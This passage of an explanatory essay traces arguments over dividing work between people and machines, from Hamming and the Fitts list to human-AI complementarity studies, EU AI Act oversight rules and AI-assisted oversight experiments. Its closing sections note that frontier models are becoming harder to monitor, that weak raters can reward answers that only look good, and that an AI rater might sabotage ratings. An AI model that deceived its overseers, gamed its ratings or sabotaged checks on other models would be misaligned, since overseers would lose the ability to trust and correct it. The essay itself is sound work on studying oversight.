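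| Doing many different things at once | Bandwidth in and out |

Hamming's remaining advantages of machines, which are economics, hostile environments and personnel problems, have no match in the 1951 list. Economics and personnel are a manager's reasons for buying a machine. The 1951 report did discuss staffing and training, but deliberately avoided weighing costs. Hamming also left out the half of the list that covers what people do better. One entry there would have contradicted him, because the psychologists assigned long-term memory to people, while he assigned it to machines, using the example of one that never forgets a disease. The psychologists had expected changes of this kind and warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build.

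Nehemiah Jordan attacked such lists in 1963. De Winter and Dodou recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) that he accepted the facts in them but rejected the comparison. If engineers describe a person in the same terms as a machine, they can always try to build a machine that scores higher, and they end up trying to "design the man out of the system". Jordan held that people and machines are complementary. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

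Fitts came to share some of these doubts. In 1962 he called his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also wrote that once people understand how a person performs a function, they should be able to build a machine that does it as well or better. Hamming's bracketed remark about "clearly specified" tasks is very close to this idea.

De Winter and Dodou defended the lists, arguing that the 1951 report credited people with abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms, such as inductive reasoning. That defence has weakened because, as they acknowledge, machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers. Their stronger reply is that calling people and machines complementary does not tell an engineer whether to automate a particular task.

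Jordan's objection applies more strongly to Hamming's ten advantages than to Fitts's lists, because Hamming compared people with machines only on things machines do better. But Hamming used his list to answer students who insisted that people were superior, not to assign work. When he described actual jobs, he gave the person and the machine different things to do.

Hamming's idea of an equivalent job also avoids a later form of the objection. Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that deciding "who does what" fails because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills. They preferred to ask how to make people and machines get along. Hamming expected the job to change, as it had when small computers entered the Bell Labs laboratories, but he said much less about how the person's skills would have to change.

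## Does a person working with a machine improve the result, or keep it safe?

Hamming wrote that the combination of person and machine was what mattered, and he offered no measurements. Many people now defend the combination on the grounds that the person keeps the machine in check. Hamming never argued for that, and either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong and one of those 10 would be disastrous. A supervisor who stops the disaster but wrongly reverses 15 good decisions makes the system safer but increases the number of mistakes from 10 to 24. If a writer and a program divide the chapters of a manual between them, they may well produce a better manual even though neither checks the other's work.

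### Why a pair could do better

Complementarity is the case in which a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. When both answer the same questions, it depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose that both answer 100 yes/no questions, that the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. On average the answers divide like this:

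| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

At least one of them is right on 98 questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would score 98%. Always following the machine gives 90%. They disagree on 26 questions, and tossing a coin on those gives 72 + 13 = 85%, which is worse than ignoring the person. To beat the machine, whoever chooses must pick the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (69%).

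The better the machine, the less a person can add. If the machine is right 99% of the time, always choosing correctly when it and the person disagree gives 99.8%, only 0.8 points better. The machine is also right in 96% of those disagreements, so whoever chooses has to be extremely good to help at all. This supports Licklider's view of the partnership as an interim stage. But those 0.8 points are four-fifths of the machine's errors, which would be well worth removing if each one could kill somebody.

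People and machines tend to make errors on the same questions, because a question that is hard for a person is often hard for a machine too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions, many of them about spotting lies or unsafe plans by AI systems. Committees of three paid raters got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have been right and Sonnet wrong on about 22% of the questions, but the actual figure was 12.7%. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have given 78.0% instead of 87%. That would still be a large gain over either alone, if anyone can find a way to choose.

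### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising where people outperformed the AI and in work that involved creating content.

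Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the data. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, they found much the same result. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better performer by 0.35. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain, but the agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

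Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that people do better with the machine than without it, but not that the two together do better than the machine alone. Hamming's remark about nurses and ward computers has the same limitation, since he compared nurses working with a computer only with nurses who had none.

Results also varied widely around these averages, and pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding fits Hamming's examples, in which the chemist and the program do different things. It is also consistent with the arithmetic above, because nobody has to choose between two answers when each partner handles a different question.

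Studies in medicine, where Hamming expected programs to match the average doctor, have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without the chatbot GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

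The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports more encouraging results from an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people alone or models alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. The researchers combined the diagnoses of people and models, whereas in the GPT-4 trial each physician had to decide how much to trust the chatbot. So doctors may be able to improve a machine's diagnosis even if they are poor at judging when to accept its advice. Neither study involved real patients.

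In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online chess tournament against rivals who included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

In a newer case, from mathematics, people improved a machine's proof after it had finished. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October 2026, concerns two problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes roughly n² steps for n numbers. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes roughly n³. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, but the paper lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The importance is theoretical, since for a million numbers the new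 3SUM exponent by itself saves only about 1% of the steps. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

The published proof is therefore better than the machine's. The people may not have been needed, since the model might have made the same improvements if someone had asked for them. But a simpler proof is easier for other mathematicians to learn from, which is a gain if the purpose of computation is insight.

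### Can a person keep the machine in check?

Hamming doubted that a person working with a machine keeps the result safe, and he ruled out a human backup for much fast or dull work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why such a backup is likely to fail.

Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually including taking over when something goes wrong. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses the skill and is out of practice when an emergency requires it. The operator must also watch the system, but even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers also install an automatic controller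 because it does the job better than the operator, then expect the operator to judge whether it is working properly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

Even an alert, well-trained person can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This tendency is often reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine makes one error in 1,000 cases, and that a reviewer catches 80% of errors but also objects to 5% of correct outputs. The reviewer will raise about 51 objections in those 1,000 cases, and on average fewer than one will be justified. A reviewer with that record will learn to defer to the machine, and will nearly always be right to do so.

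The European Union nevertheless requires human oversight by law. Article 14 of its AI Act, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. Providers must also supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

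These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards matter because, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

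The clause on awareness looks weak, since people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related objection that the law, by focusing on the provider, neglects the design of the system and the setting where people use it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggested that they mostly could not. He argued that such rules can do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the person nominally in charge of it. He wanted institutions to be responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that its proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would then review the plan.

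A good reply came from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They accepted that the evidence is mixed and asked what an overseer would need in order to reduce risk. Their answer has four parts:

- the power to change what the system does or what follows from it
- enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know how to reduce it
- enough self-control to act, which includes being able to stay attentive
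- the intention to do the job properly

A person whose stop button does nothing has no power to stop the machine. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may lack the self-control the job needs, even with a good button. On this view, many of the failures Green describes come from badly designed jobs, and better design could prevent some of them. Sterz and colleagues describe one promising design, in which a program offers a short list of answers that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. A person chooses only when the list has more than one entry, and this has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

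The reply explains how oversight could work, but it cannot show that any particular overseer meets the four conditions, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. Utah's prescribing pilots, for instance, measure how often a program and a doctor agree, not whether the doctor would catch the program's mistakes. A regulator could test that directly by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the doctor finds.

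### Overseeing AI with the help of AI

AI developers rely on people's judgements to train and evaluate their models. If the raters miss errors, training can reward answers that merely look good. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the difficulty is growing, because many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening. One response is assisted oversight, also called scalable or amplified oversight, in which people use AI tools to help them judge an AI system's work. It is the AI safety proposal closest to Hamming's idea, and it links improving the result to keeping it safe, because the person and the AI tools must judge better together than either would alone to keep the AI system in check.

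*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate.

1. An AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, and reaches a verdict.
2. It does this 50 times. The most common verdict becomes its answer, and the share of valid runs that agree becomes its confidence.
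3. If confidence is above 62%, the AI's answer stands. The remaining 280 sentences go to people.
4. Those people see the AI's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. The majority answer among them is final.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who see the evidence on those sentences | 91.3% |

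The full method removed almost 30% of the errors that the AI made alone. It worked because the AI's confidence predicted its errors fairly well. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while unaided people were right 71.3% of the time. The researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it did well on these same sentences, which makes the result look a little better than it should, but a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone.

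The information shown to raters made a large difference to their performance. When the display included the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Many raters over-relied on the AI's information even though the researchers had warned them in several places that it could mislead them. This is a problem for a law that calls for overseers to remain aware of their bias, and it supports the critics who want attention to design.

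In a later round, the raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending them the uncertain sentences still gave better results than using the AI alone. But showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Later tests on other tasks have gone less well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. Sending uncertain questions to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. For the questions on which the model was least sure, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's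 37.7%, but with 122 test questions the difference was less than one question. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. They got only slightly better at catching errors, and that change could have been due to chance.

The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues is more worrying because its questions are closer to the work of overseeing AI. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even with the best rule for each, choosing between the person's answer and the AI's averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two. Help from the AI also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees without help were right 36.7% of the time, while those that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. On detailed plans that were unsafe, committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%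 with help. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop. The study also didn't test the evidence-only display that had worked at Google DeepMind.

A developer could replace the people with a second AI as the check. Jain and colleagues object that an AI rater might learn to sabotage the ratings, and that people are the authority on what people want. When Shi and colleagues paired Sonnet with Gemini, the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. Choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for choosing perfectly between a model and a committee of people working without help.
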